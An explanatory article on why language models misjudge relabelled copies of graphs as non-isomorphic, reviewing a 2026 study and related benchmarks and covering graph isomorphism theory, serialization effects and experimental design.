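# Why language models fail silently on relabelled versions of familiar tasks such as graph isomorphism

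## What is a structure-preserving variant of a task?

A structure-preserving variant of a task has different symbols or a different layout but the same relations, so the correct answer stays the same up to renaming. For example, an equation in x and y has the same solutions when the unknowns are called a and b, and renaming a program's variables doesn't change what the program does. Such variants are common in logic, algebra and programming, and a person who understands the task can usually recognize them as the same problem.

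Large language models learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. Some solve a problem in its familiar wording but fail on a renamed version, and their answers give no sign of the failure. Graph isomorphism is a convenient test case because the problem is to decide whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. In *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure*, Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige (2026) tested three language models on this problem. For most pairs of a graph and its relabelled copy, the models wrongly answered that the two were different. Nobody has yet established the cause.

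### Graphs and isomorphism

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. The nodes might represent towns, for example, and the edges the railway lines between them. In the simplest kind of graph, edges have no direction or length, so two graphs on the same nodes differ only in which pairs are joined.

The graph with nodes 0, 1, 2 and 3 and edges 0-1, 0-3, 1-2 and 2-3 is a four-cycle, because its edges lead from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and back to 0. If it is drawn as a square, the two pairs without an edge, 0-2 and 1-3, are opposite corners.

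Relabelling means replacing the names consistently throughout. Suppose that 0 becomes 2, 1 becomes 0, 2 becomes 3 and 3 becomes 1. Because this uses the same four names in a different arrangement, mathematicians also call it a permutation. The edges change as follows:

| Original edge | After relabelling |
|---|---|
| 0-1 | 0-2 |
| 0-3 | 1-2 |
| 1-2 | 0-3 |
| 2-3 | 1-3 |

In sorted order, the new list is 0-2, 0-3, 1-2, 1-3. Only 0-3 and 1-2 also appear in the old list, but the edge that was written 0-3 is now written 1-2, and vice versa. The graph is still a square, with its corners in the order 0, 2, 1, 3.

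The formal definition makes "the same apart from names" exact. Write $G_1 = (V_1, E_1)$ for a graph with node set $V_1$ and edge set $E_1$, and $G_2 = (V_2, E_2)$ for another. The two are isomorphic if there is a one-to-one matching $\phi$ of all the nodes of $G_1$ with all the nodes of $G_2$ such that, for every pair of nodes u and v,

$$(u,v) \in E_1 \iff (\phi(u),\phi(v)) \in E_2.$$

The double arrow means that every edge must be matched to an edge, and every pair without an edge to a pair without one. In the example, the pairs without an edge, 0-2 and 1-3, become 2-3 and 0-1, neither of which is in the new list, so the matching passes. Without the second requirement, the four-cycle would count as the same graph as one with all six possible edges.

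An experimenter can usually make an isomorphic pair without solving anything, by taking any graph and permuting the names of its vertices. The permutation is the matching that the definition requires, so the correct answer is known before any model is tested.

### Why counting neighbours is not enough

The degree of a node is the number of its neighbours, and the degree sequence of a graph is the sorted list of all its degrees. Relabelling the nodes doesn't change this list, so if counting neighbours gives two graphs different degree sequences, they are not isomorphic. Two graphs with the same degree sequence may still not be isomorphic.

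One graph on six nodes is a six-cycle, with the edges 0-1, 1-2, 2-3, 3-4, 4-5 and 0-5. Another consists of two separate triangles, with the edges 0-1, 0-2, 1-2, 3-4, 3-5 and 4-5. Both graphs have six edges, and every node has two neighbours. But no matching of their nodes preserves the edges, because it would have to send each triangle to a triangle, and the six-cycle has none. The six-cycle also has a path between any two nodes, while the second graph has no path from one triangle to the other.

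Colour refinement, the simplest version of the Weisfeiler–Leman method, also fails to tell the two graphs apart. It starts by giving all nodes the same colour, then splits them into groups according to the colours of their neighbours, and repeats this until nothing changes. In both graphs, every node starts with two neighbours of the same colour, so no split occurs and all six nodes keep the same colour.

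Judging by how similar the edge lists look would give the wrong answer for both pairs of graphs. The six-cycle and the two triangles share four of their six edges (0-1, 1-2, 3-4 and 4-5) but are not isomorphic, while the two four-cycles share only half of theirs even though they are isomorphic.

### How many labelled forms a graph has

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways (written 4!) to assign four names to four nodes. A four-cycle, drawn as a square, can turn or flip onto itself in eight ways, so the 24 assignments yield only 24 / 8 = 3 different sets of edges. Because of the same eight symmetries, eight different matchings, including the one in the table, prove the two four-cycles isomorphic.

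If a graph has no symmetries, all n! ways of assigning n names to its nodes give different edge sets. For 20 nodes, that is about 2.4 × 10^18 edge sets, and a program that wrote out a million every second would need some 77,000 years to list them. Changing the order of the edges, or of the two names within an edge, gives still more written forms. A four-cycle with fixed labels has 384, because its four edges can be listed in 24 orders and each edge can be written in either direction.

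No training set can contain every relabelled copy of a 20-node graph, so a system that is right about all of them cannot be relying on memory alone. It must have some procedure whose result does not depend on the node names. A language model may still be able to learn such a procedure.

### From a graph to a text

A language model receives a graph as text, and someone has to choose how to write it down. That choice is the serialization. Thushalika and colleagues used three common ones. An edge list names the connected pairs one by one. An edge index, a format from software for machine learning on graphs, stores the nodes at the two ends of the edges as sequences of numbers. An adjacency matrix has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge exists and a 0 where none does. In the edge list and the matrix, the four-cycle and its relabelled copy look like this:

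| Serialization | Original | Relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Edge list | 0-1, 0-3, 1-2, 2-3 | 0-2, 0-3, 1-2, 1-3 |
| Adjacency matrix, row by row | 0101, 1010, 0101, 1010 | 0011, 0011, 1100, 1100 |

The original's matrix is a chequerboard and the copy's is four solid blocks, so the two look very different.

Software first splits the text into tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. The model represents each token by an embedding, a long list of numbers adjusted during training. The embedding of "0" therefore reflects the texts in which that token occurred, including prices, dates and football scores. Those uses are irrelevant to the graph, where the name 0 carries no information beyond its role in the list of edges. Relabelling doesn't change the graph's structure, but it changes the tokens and therefore the embeddings from which the model's computation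 starts.

Invariance means giving the same answer to all versions of a problem that differ only in symbols or layout. If the answer contains names, they have to change along with those in the question. For example, the neighbours of node 0 in the original four-cycle are 1 and 3. In the copy, node 0 has become node 2, and its neighbours are 0 and 1, the new names of 1 and 3. Mathematicians call this equivariance rather than invariance, but it requires the same thing of the model.

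Some systems have this property by design. In a graph neural network, a type of model made for graph data, each node repeatedly pools the numbers that represent its neighbours, for instance by adding them up. The sum does not depend on the neighbours' order or names. Thushalika and colleagues point out that a language model's architecture does not enforce this invariance. The model may still become invariant through training, to some degree and on some tasks.

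A system can be invariant and still give wrong answers. A simple graph neural network that starts every node with the same numbers gives the same output for the six-cycle and the two triangles, for the same reason that colour refinement cannot separate them. A program that always answers "non-isomorphic" is also invariant, but it is wrong about every isomorphic pair.

### Silent failure

A conventional program generally stops with an error message when it encounters an undefined name, but a language model that goes wrong on unfamiliar names generally produces an answer anyway. Suppose a model must reply with one of two labels, as one of the prompts in the study by Thushalika and colleagues required. The label "non-isomorphic" is correct for the six-cycle and the two triangles but wrong for the two four-cycles. Because the reply is the same word in both cases, nobody could tell from the reply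 alone which one was wrong.

A model fails silently when it gives a wrong answer in the same form and with the same confidence as a right one. Whether a failure is silent depends partly on what the user asks for. If the reply had to include a certificate (here, a list matching each node in one graph to a node in the other), anyone could check a claim of isomorphism edge by edge.

### Three kinds of change

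Studies that test models on altered problems often group different kinds of alteration together. Three kinds should be kept separate, because a drop in a model's score means something different for each.

The cleanest variant replaces the symbols with fresh, neutral ones. If f, k, m and t replace 0, 1, 2 and 3, the four-cycle becomes f-k, f-t, k-m, m-t. These letters have no established role in a graph, so they have no old meaning to conflict with the new one. Permuting the node numbers is a variant of the same kind, but the two graphs in an isomorphism question may both use the name 0 for nodes that do not correspond. A reader who treats those nodes as the same will see differences that do not exist.

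A different kind of variant gives familiar symbols new meanings. For example, a dash could mark a pair of nodes with *no* edge between them, while every other pair has one. The four-cycle is then written 0-2, 1-3. The relations are preserved because the new rule recovers the whole cycle, but a reader who slips back into the usual meaning sees a different graph, with two separate edges, and gets no warning of the mistake. The same difficulty arises in arithmetic where the plus sign stands for multiplication, and in a programming exercise that swaps the names of two standard functions. Errors on such tasks may come from interference by the old meaning, which a test with neutral symbols largely avoids.

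Other changes alter the problem or its difficulty. Replacing the edge 2-3 in the four-cycle with 0-2 leaves the other three edges unchanged but turns the graph into a triangle with a tail, so the correct answer changes. Some changes keep the method of solution but add work, such as going from four nodes to twenty, using longer numbers in a sum, or adding a condition to a word problem. A lower score after such a change is not evidence that the model depends on particular symbols, because the new question may just be harder.

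Only changes that introduce new symbols or reassign the meanings of existing ones preserve the task's structure. The correct answer then stays the same, but the effort needed to reach it may change. An invented name may take up several tokens where a digit took one, and a dash whose meaning is reversed adds a step of translation. A careful experiment has to allow for both the longer text and the extra step.

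### How hard is graph isomorphism?

The simplest method is to try every matching, which takes up to 24 attempts for four nodes and 40,320 for eight, and is impractical for 20. Theorists therefore ask whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists, one whose running time on n nodes never exceeds some fixed power of n. Checking a proposed matching is quick, so the problem is in the class NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for it or shown that it is NP-complete, meaning among the hardest problems in NP.

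For three decades the best general method for graph isomorphism was a 1983 algorithm by László Babai and Eugene Luks, with a running time of about $\exp(\sqrt{n \log n})$. In November 2015 Babai announced a quasipolynomial algorithm, meaning its running time stays below $2^{(\log n)^k}$ for some constant k. This is close to a polynomial bound, which has the form $2^{k \log n}$. In a blog post at the time, *G. Phi. Fo. Fum*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that, as a rule of thumb, a quasipolynomial algorithm is in practice better than one that takes $n^{50}$ steps and worse than one that takes $n^2$. Babai later had to replace one of the recursive steps, and Harald Helfgott's detailed exposition of the corrected algorithm gives the bound $\exp(O((\log n)^3))$.

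In November 2026, Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz lowered the exponent from the cube of the logarithm to its square in *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions*. The resulting bound is $n^{O(\log n)}$, a power of n whose exponent grows very slowly with n. The obstacle has been larger graphs that resemble the six-cycle and the two triangles, in which large sets of nodes stay indistinguishable however long one refines the local information. Methods in the line of Luks and Babai get further by treating all the remaining possible relabellings as a permutation group, a single algebraic object, and narrowing it down without listing its members. Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz also note that graphs hard for one method need not be hard for others. Jin-Yi Cai, Martin Fürer and Neil Immerman constructed pairs of graphs that defeat much stronger versions of the Weisfeiler–Leman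 method, but a different algorithm handles those graphs in time proportional to their size.

The question of a polynomial-time algorithm was thus still open in November 2026, even though AI systems had by then settled many old problems in the theory of computation. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, by Fortnow's count (2026, *Open No More*). *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026), a catalogue of that release, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science. None is an algorithm for graph isomorphism, and the nearest concerns the complexity of Weisfeiler–Leman refinement. In late November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that the algebraic classes VP and VNP differ, as Aaronson (2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*) reported. That theorem concerns how hard certain polynomials are to compute and does not resolve the question about graph isomorphism.

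A proof that no polynomial-time algorithm exists would be an even bigger result, because graph isomorphism is in NP and the proof would also show that P and NP differ. Fortnow wrote that none of the October results brought that question closer to an answer.

All of this concerns the worst case as n grows. Aaronson remarked in a 2015 post that the problem had been easy in practice for decades, because anyone could download a free program called nauty and run it. Readers objected that some highly structured graphs make nauty very slow, and theorists have since proved exponential lower bounds for a broad family of methods of that type. But someone designed these graphs to be difficult, and small graphs don't cause this problem.

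This is because a sensible search abandons a matching as soon as it cannot work. To match the two four-cycles, the search has four choices for node 0, then two for node 1, which must go to a neighbour, and the rest follow. To match the six-cycle with the two triangles, it matches node 0 to a corner of a triangle, and nodes 1 and 5 must then take the other two corners, in either order. Those corners are joined by an edge and nodes 1 and 5 are not, so the search fails after three nodes. The same happens whichever corner node 0 takes, so the search ends after 12 attempts instead of 720. The relabelled graphs that Thushalika and colleagues gave to language models had between 5 and 20 nodes, and ordinary software can test graphs of that size in a fraction of a second.

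## What do models answer when shown a graph and a relabelled copy?

The three language models that Thushalika and colleagues tested answered "non-isomorphic" to most pairs of graphs, whether or not the graphs were isomorphic. They therefore scored close to 100% on the non-isomorphic pairs and very low on the isomorphic ones. The low scores could reflect a failure to recognise relabelled graphs or a general bias towards one answer, and the experiment only partly separates the two explanations.

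### The two sets of graphs

The study appeared in June 2026 and was revised in October. It covers OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, all smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026. The experimenters set the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each token, to zero.

The first experiment used 400 pairs of non-isomorphic graphs with 8 to 15 nodes, in four categories of 100. In one category the two graphs differed in their number of nodes, in another in their number of edges, and in a third in both. Counting nodes and edges is enough to distinguish the graphs in these 300 pairs. In the remaining 100 pairs, the two graphs had the same number of nodes, the same number of edges and the same degree sequence, but differed in their cycles or other larger patterns, like the six-cycle and the two triangles.

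Thushalika and colleagues describe this last category as pairs that colour refinement cannot separate, but equal degree sequences don't guarantee this. A path of five nodes and a triangle with a separate edge both have the degrees 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, but colour refinement tells them apart because the ends of the path have neighbours of degree 2 and the ends of the separate edge have neighbours of degree 1. Still, the pairs in this category are the only non-isomorphic pairs that simple counting cannot distinguish.

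The second experiment used 400 random connected graphs, 100 each with 5, 10, 15 and 20 nodes. Each was paired with a randomly relabelled copy, so the correct answer was always "isomorphic".

Every model received each pair as an edge list, an edge index and an adjacency matrix, and under two prompts, which gave 2,400 answers per model in each experiment. The minimal prompt contained only the question of whether the graphs were isomorphic. The instructed prompt also defined isomorphism, included a warning that node names are arbitrary and allowed only a label as the reply, so models could not write down degrees or try out a matching.

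### Near-perfect on one set, very poor on the other

Sensitivity is the share of isomorphic pairs that a model judges isomorphic, and specificity is the share of non-isomorphic pairs that it judges non-isomorphic. Each cell in the table gives sensitivity, then specificity, in per cent.

| Model and prompt | Edge list | Edge index | Adjacency matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, minimal | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.5 / 100.0 |
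| GPT-4o-mini, instructed | 11.2 / 99.8 | 16.0 / 98.8 | 18.0 / 91.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, minimal | 0.2 / 100.0 | 0.2 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 100.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, minimal | 11.2 / 98.8 | 6.0 / 99.5 | 2.0 / 97.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, instructed | 31.5 / 99.0 | 39.2 / 98.2 | 4.5 / 100.0 |

Llama had the best sensitivity, recognizing 157 of 400 relabelled copies (39.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 34.6 to 44.1%). All 18 confidence intervals lie entirely below the 50% that a coin toss would score, so the models leaned heavily towards one answer. This contradicts the June version, which described the results as statistically no different from random guessing.

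Consider a program that ignores its input and always prints "non-isomorphic". Its specificity is 100% and its sensitivity is 0%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two, gives such a program no credit for its fixed answer:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity}}{2} = \frac{0 + 100}{2} = 50\%.$$

In the first experiment, this program would have tied with Gemini, beaten Llama and been right about all 100 pairs with equal degree sequences. The June version raised the possibility that high scores on those pairs reflect structural reasoning beyond what colour refinement can do, but rejected it because of the second experiment. The first experiment alone could not have supported it, since a program that doesn't read the graphs does just as well.

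By balanced accuracy, Gemini stays at 50% in all six conditions. GPT-4o-mini ranges from 50 to 57%, and Llama from 50 to 69%.

### What the warning about names changed

The instructed prompt affected the three models differently. Each number below is a count out of 1,200, converted from the published percentages and added up over the three serializations to make comparison easier.

| Model | Relabelled copies called isomorphic: minimal, then instructed | Non-isomorphic pairs called isomorphic: minimal, then instructed |
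|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2, then 181 | 0, then 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2, then 0 | 0, then 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77, then 301 | 17, then 11 |

The warning had no notable effect on Gemini. With it, Llama called about four times as many relabelled copies isomorphic and made slightly fewer mistakes on the non-isomorphic pairs, so it distinguished the two better. GPT-4o-mini also called many more relabelled copies isomorphic, but it gave more false "isomorphic" answers too, and 36 of these 40 errors were on the 100 pairs with equal degree sequences.

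We cannot credit these changes to the warning alone, because the instructed prompt also added a definition and restricted the form of the reply. A third prompt with the same definition and reply restriction but no warning would have shown how much the warning contributed.

### A preference for one answer, or no ability to tell?

A response bias is a preference for one answer whatever the input. It differs from an inability to tell isomorphic from non-isomorphic pairs, and a model can have either or both. For example, a model might internally score how alike two graphs are and answer "isomorphic" only when the score passes a threshold. If the threshold is very high, the model will answer "non-isomorphic" nearly every time, even if isomorphic pairs score higher on average.

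Comparing how often a model answers "isomorphic" for isomorphic and non-isomorphic pairs can show whether it distinguishes them despite its bias. Gemini gave that answer for 2 of 2,400 relabelled copies and none of the 2,400 non-isomorphic pairs. This difference is too small to distinguish Gemini from a program that always prints the same label. Gemini may still have had relevant information, since a strong enough bias against answering "isomorphic" would hide it.

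Llama's best condition, the edge index with the instructed prompt, was different because Llama distinguished relabelled copies from non-isomorphic pairs, despite a strong bias towards answering "non-isomorphic". It answered "isomorphic" to 157 of 400 relabelled copies but to only 7 of 400 non-isomorphic pairs. In a collection with equal numbers of both, its "isomorphic" answers would be right about 96% of the time and its "non-isomorphic" answers about 62%.

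Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for yes-or-no judgements of this kind, puts a number on the distinction. Let H be the share of isomorphic pairs called isomorphic and F the share of non-isomorphic pairs called isomorphic. If z converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve, the separation between the two kinds of pair is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

A d′ of zero means the model can't tell the two kinds of pair apart. In Llama's best condition, H is 0.3925 and F is 0.0175, so d′ is about −0.27 + 2.11 = 1.8. If the internal scores follow two bell curves of equal width, moving the model's threshold to the midpoint between them would raise its accuracy from 69% to about 82%. This assumption is untested, so the 82% only illustrates how much a bias can lower accuracy.

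Counting nodes, edges or neighbours alone does not explain why the instructed Llama called relabelled copies isomorphic more often than non-isomorphic pairs. Counting could identify the three quarters of non-isomorphic pairs that differ in the number of nodes or edges, but not the pairs with equal degree sequences. Over the three serializations, Llama called 4 of 300 such pairs isomorphic (1.3%), against 25% of relabelled copies.

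GPT-4o-mini does much worse on the same comparison. Under the instructed prompt it called 12% of the non-isomorphic pairs with equal degree sequences isomorphic and 15% of the relabelled copies, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With the adjacency matrix, it called at least 30 of the 100 non-isomorphic pairs with equal degree sequences isomorphic, but only 18% of the true copies. The figure of 30 follows from its 34 errors on non-isomorphic pairs in that format, since the totals by category show that at most four were on other kinds of pairs. The longer prompt seems to have made GPT-4o-mini more likely to answer "isomorphic" when simple counts agreed, without helping it to recognize a relabelled graph.

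The three models in this study behave differently, so a single accuracy figure for language models would hide the differences between them. Gemini gives nearly the same answer every time. Once counting is ruled out, GPT-4o-mini barely distinguishes isomorphic from non-isomorphic pairs, while Llama does so to some extent.

### What the design leaves open

Every isomorphic pair in the study was relabelled, so the experimenters never tested a model on the same graph twice with the same names. Without this control, (G, G), the results don't establish whether relabelling caused the errors. Relabelling could not be the cause if a model also answered "non-isomorphic" to two identical lists. Recognizing identical lists and failing only on relabelled ones would be strong evidence that it was the cause.

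The second experiment measures sensitivity. Like the first, it does not measure invariance, although the study describes it as a test of that property. A model that always gave the same answer would be invariant, yet it would score zero on this experiment. To test invariance, researchers could ask a model about a pair of graphs, rename the nodes of one of them, ask again and count how often the answer changes.

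The two sets also came from different generators. The non-isomorphic graphs had 8 to 15 nodes, while half of the relabelled graphs had 5 or 20, and the sets may have differed in density too. How often a model answers "isomorphic" could depend on such properties, so part of the difference between Llama's two error rates may come from differences between the graphs. This also applies to the comparison with pairs of equal degree sequence, because such pairs must be specially selected or constructed, while the relabelled graphs were random.

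The results also give no breakdown by graph size. Llama's 157 successes might include all 100 of the five-node graphs and 57 larger ones, or about 39 at every size. The first pattern would suggest a method that works on small graphs but fails as the work grows, while the second would suggest that success depends on something other than the amount of work.

Randomly relabelling a small graph sometimes reproduces the original edges. This happens one time in five for a five-node star, where one centre is joined to the other four nodes, one time in twelve for a five-cycle, and always for a graph with every possible edge. Unless the generator discarded these cases, a few of the five-node "relabelled" pairs were in effect identical pairs, and separate results for them would have been informative.

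The study also did not compare the models' direct answers with answers given after written reasoning. This matters for all three models, because a forced one-word reply tests something narrower than the ability to solve the problem by working through it. It matters especially for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can run with or without reasoning before it answers.

Finally, accuracy varied with the serialization, but this is weak evidence of pattern matching. The June version counted it as further evidence because format should not affect a true structural reasoner. All three formats contain the same graph, but they require different amounts of work to read, and a person with a sound method might also make more mistakes with a 20-by-20 matrix of zeros and ones than with a list of edges. The easiest format also differed between models. Under the instructed prompt, GPT-4o-mini did best with the matrix,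 while Llama did worst with it. Format affects performance on other graph tasks too, and *Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models that read graphs as text do not guarantee consistent outputs.

The June version concluded that models lack robust structural reasoning on this problem and suggested "an architectural limitation rather than a remediable prompting issue", though its limitations section acknowledged that the experiments could not distinguish a fundamental limit from reliance on patterns learned in training. The October revision narrows the claims and reports sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy. Its listed limitations include the absence of identical pairs, a reasoning condition and results by size, as well as the use of different generators. The narrower finding covers only how three models answered under these prompts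 and leaves the cause open.

### An earlier test with the same result

The June version also said that, to its authors' knowledge, no earlier work had systematically tested language models on graph isomorphism. The revision cites *IsoBench* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which had included graph isomorphism two years earlier as one of ten tasks used to compare how models handle the same problem as text and as an image.

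Their design avoids several of the difficulties above. It uses 64 isomorphic and 64 non-isomorphic pairs, and the two graphs in each pair have the same node and edge counts. They made the isomorphic pairs by random relabelling and the non-isomorphic pairs by sampling two graphs separately. Because the two classes are the same size, plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and a constant answer scores 50%.

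| Model | Image | Adjacency matrix | Description in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0 | 62.5 | 57.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 49.2 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 46.9 | 47.7 | 36.7 |
| PaLM 2 | – | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 51.6 | 50.0 | 53.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | – | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | – | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50.0 | – | – |

Nine of the 18 results are exactly 50.0%. A model that tossed a fair coin for each of the 128 pairs would get exactly 64 right only about 7% of the time, so we would expect one or two such results, not nine. A much better explanation is that the models gave the same answer every time. Fu and colleagues note that across the benchmark the open-source models tended to give a default answer regardless of the input. They don't report which answer that was on the isomorphism task, and a model would score 50% by always giving either one, so we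 cannot tell from their figures whether these models shared the later preference for "non-isomorphic".

GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, getting 80 of 128 answers right (62.5%) with the adjacency matrix. That is better than chance would normally produce, though it is the best of 18 results. As with Llama, at least one model may have had a limited ability to tell isomorphic pairs from non-isomorphic ones. For the weaker models, the *IsoBench* results suggest that giving a fixed answer explains much of their performance, on pairs where counting nodes and edges cannot show whether the graphs are isomorphic.

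### When "non-isomorphic" is not an option

Another way to remove the bias is to tell the model that the graphs are isomorphic and ask it to match their nodes. Dai, Qu and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Do Large Language Models Understand Graph Patterns?*, with graphs of 5 to 35 nodes. They shuffled the nodes and changed their names from numbers between 0 and 35 to numbers between 100 and 135, so no name appeared in both graphs.

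Some models did very well with edge lists. GPT-4o found a correct matching for 94% of the smallest graphs and 94% of the largest, which had 25 to 35 nodes, and Claude 3 Opus went from 94% to 100%. But with adjacency lists, which give each node's neighbours, GPT-4o matched only 30% of the smallest graphs and none of the larger ones, and Claude 3 Opus scored between 18% and 41%.

The contrast is a reason for caution about the high scores. Dai and colleagues read outputs and found that GPT-4o and Claude mostly compared the two edge lists directly instead of working out degrees. This is easy if the copy keeps its edges in the original order, because the first edge in one list corresponds to the first in the other, and so on, but it would fail if the edges were reordered. This method would also explain why accuracy did not fall as the graphs grew.

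In *G1*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) found that models did far worse on a similar matching task. They trained small Qwen models on 50 graph tasks by rewarding correct answers. On isomorphic matching, the models were initially so inaccurate that often every attempt was wrong, which left no correct answers to reward. Their graphs also came as edge lists, with 5 to 35 nodes. The models were much smaller than GPT-4o, so we can't tell from this comparison whether edge order caused the difference. Neither result shows that language models in general can or cannot match relabelled graphs.

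### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would draw all its graphs from one generator, in equal numbers at each size, and build every kind of pair from the same starting graph G. To make a non-isomorphic partner H, it could swap the ends of two edges. For example, replacing edges 2-3 and 0-5 of the six-cycle with 0-2 and 3-5 produces the two triangles, and every node still has two neighbours. A swap sometimes gives a graph that is isomorphic to G, so ordinary software would have to check each result.

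The table shows what three simple methods would get right.

| Pair shown | Always "non-isomorphic" | Comparing edges by name | Matching the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| G and an exact copy | wrong | right | right |
| G and the same edges in a new order | wrong | right | right |
| G and a relabelled copy | wrong | wrong | right |
| G and H | right | right | right |
| G and a relabelled H | right | right | right |

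Thushalika and colleagues used only relabelled copies and non-isomorphic pairs. On those, always answering "not isomorphic" gives the same results as comparing edges by name, so the study cannot distinguish the two. Adding exact copies and reordered lists would separate them. A model that recognizes 95% of reordered lists but 10% of relabelled copies has trouble with names. If it recognizes 10% of both, something other than the names is causing the errors. If its accuracy is lower on reordered lists than on exact copies, the order of the text matters even when the names stay the same.

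The two kinds of non-isomorphic pair serve as a check on the bias. Relabelling makes any two lists look less alike, so it might lower the rate of "isomorphic" answers for both true copies and H. A similar fall in both rates would indicate a shift in the threshold, whereas a shrinking gap between them would indicate a loss of ability. With models like Gemini, however, the rate for H is already zero and cannot fall. The experimenter would then need a graded answer, such as the probability the model assigns to each label, and could calculate how often a randomly chosen isomorphic pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-isomorphic one. A value of 50% means no discrimination and 100% means perfect discrimination, regardless of the threshold.

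An even simpler test would be a forced choice. The model would see G and two candidates in random order, a relabelled copy of G and a relabelled H, and pick the one that matches G. A preference for the word "non-isomorphic" could not affect this choice. Repeating the test with vertex names that don't appear in G would show whether models make errors because the same number names different vertices in G and the copy. Allowing written reasoning in half of the trials would show how much answering without it contributes to the errors.

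### No published test of 2026 reasoning models

As of early December 2026, no published test appears to have given that year's reasoning models text descriptions of graph pairs, some of them relabelled copies and others non-isomorphic. Their failure rate on this task is therefore unknown, since the models in existing tests are too old to represent them.

The nearest test from 2026 concerns hypergraphs, in which one edge can join more than two nodes. In *HyperGVL*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether two hypergraphs were isomorphic, giving each hypergraph as both text and an image. Gemini 3 Flash was right 64.6% of the time and GPT-4o 59.1%, and the average was 50.6%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 82.1% on a shortest-path task with the same kind of input, even though guessing is much less likely to succeed there than on a yes-or-no question. Without separate results for isomorphic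 and non-isomorphic pairs, the 64.6% could again reflect both a bias toward one answer and some ability.

Other recent work is related but doesn't answer the question. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reran *IsoBench* with OpenAI's reasoning models o1, o3 and o4-mini, but for the graph tasks it reports how well stated confidence matched accuracy, with the three tasks combined. The survey *When Vision Meets Graphs* (2026) describes Visual Graph Arena, which tests whether models recognize isomorphic graphs in different drawings, and notes that they do worse than people. In chemistry, *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) had models match the atoms in two text forms of one molecule. The reasoning model o3-mini at its highest setting succeeded in 52% of cases and GPT-4o in none, so results from models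 that answer at once may not hold for models that reason at length.

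## How much do node names, edge order and format matter in other graph tasks?

Node names, edge order and text format also affect how well language models count edges, find shortest paths and solve other graph problems. Some models are much more sensitive than others. One small model fell from 90% to 12% on a task when the text listed every edge twice, while a much larger one averaged 88% in three of the four formats that researchers tried. Most of these tasks ask for a number or a list of nodes, so the preference for answering "non-isomorphic" seen in the isomorphism tests can't explain the errors.

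### Changing only the names

In *Talk like a Graph* (2023), Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi described the same graphs with different node names and different ways of writing edges, and found that accuracy changed with the description. Some versions numbered the nodes, while others used common first names or the names of television characters.

Zangari, Baghershahi and Medya (2026), in *Colorful Talks with Graphs*, reran two of these versions on graphs of 10 to 30 nodes. Both versions wrote the edges as pairs, but one numbered the nodes and the other named them after characters from *Friends*. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Maximum flow is the most that can travel between two nodes if each edge can carry at most one unit.

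| Task | GPT-4o, numbers | GPT-4o, *Friends* | GPT-3.5, numbers | GPT-3.5, *Friends* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle check | 89.5 | 91.5 | 60.5 | 51.5 |
| Maximum flow | 33.3 | 36.6 | 17.1 | 27.6 |
| Shortest path | 87.8 | 83.7 | 13.8 | 23.6 |
| Triangle counting | 16.0 | 11.5 | 7.0 | 3.0 |

The *Friends* names raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about ten points on two tasks and lowered it by nine on another. The differences for GPT-4o were smaller and, with at most 200 graphs per task, could be due to chance.

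Newer models show a similar pattern. *GRAIN* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on shortest-path problems with four kinds of node name: ordinary numbers, random large numbers such as 8392, meaningful names, and a mixture that included garbled strings and aliases. On plain descriptions of graphs, GPT-5-nano scored 83% with ordinary numbers and 67% with random ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 52% with meaningful names and 13% with random numbers. DeepSeek 3.2 in reasoning mode varied less, scoring between 92% and 97%.

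When the problems were written as everyday stories, GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek did best with random numbers as node names, so these are not always the hardest names. Each figure seems to come from 60 questions or fewer, so small differences are unreliable, but Gemini's 38-point gap is far too large to be chance. The mixed names also add work, because a reader has to notice when two names refer to the same node.

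### Separating names, edges and syntax

In *Lost in Serialization*, the most detailed study of these effects, Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues divide a written graph into three parts. Node labelling is the choice of node names. Edge encoding is the choice between an edge list, an adjacency list and an adjacency matrix, and the order of the entries. Syntax is the notation in which these are written, such as plain text, JSON or Python code.

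Renaming the nodes doesn't change the amount of work a task requires, but changing the edge encoding may. In an adjacency list, all the neighbours of node 0 are on one line. In a shuffled edge list they can be anywhere, so finding them means reading the whole list. A drop in accuracy after relabelling is therefore better evidence than a drop after shuffling that a model depends on particular symbols.

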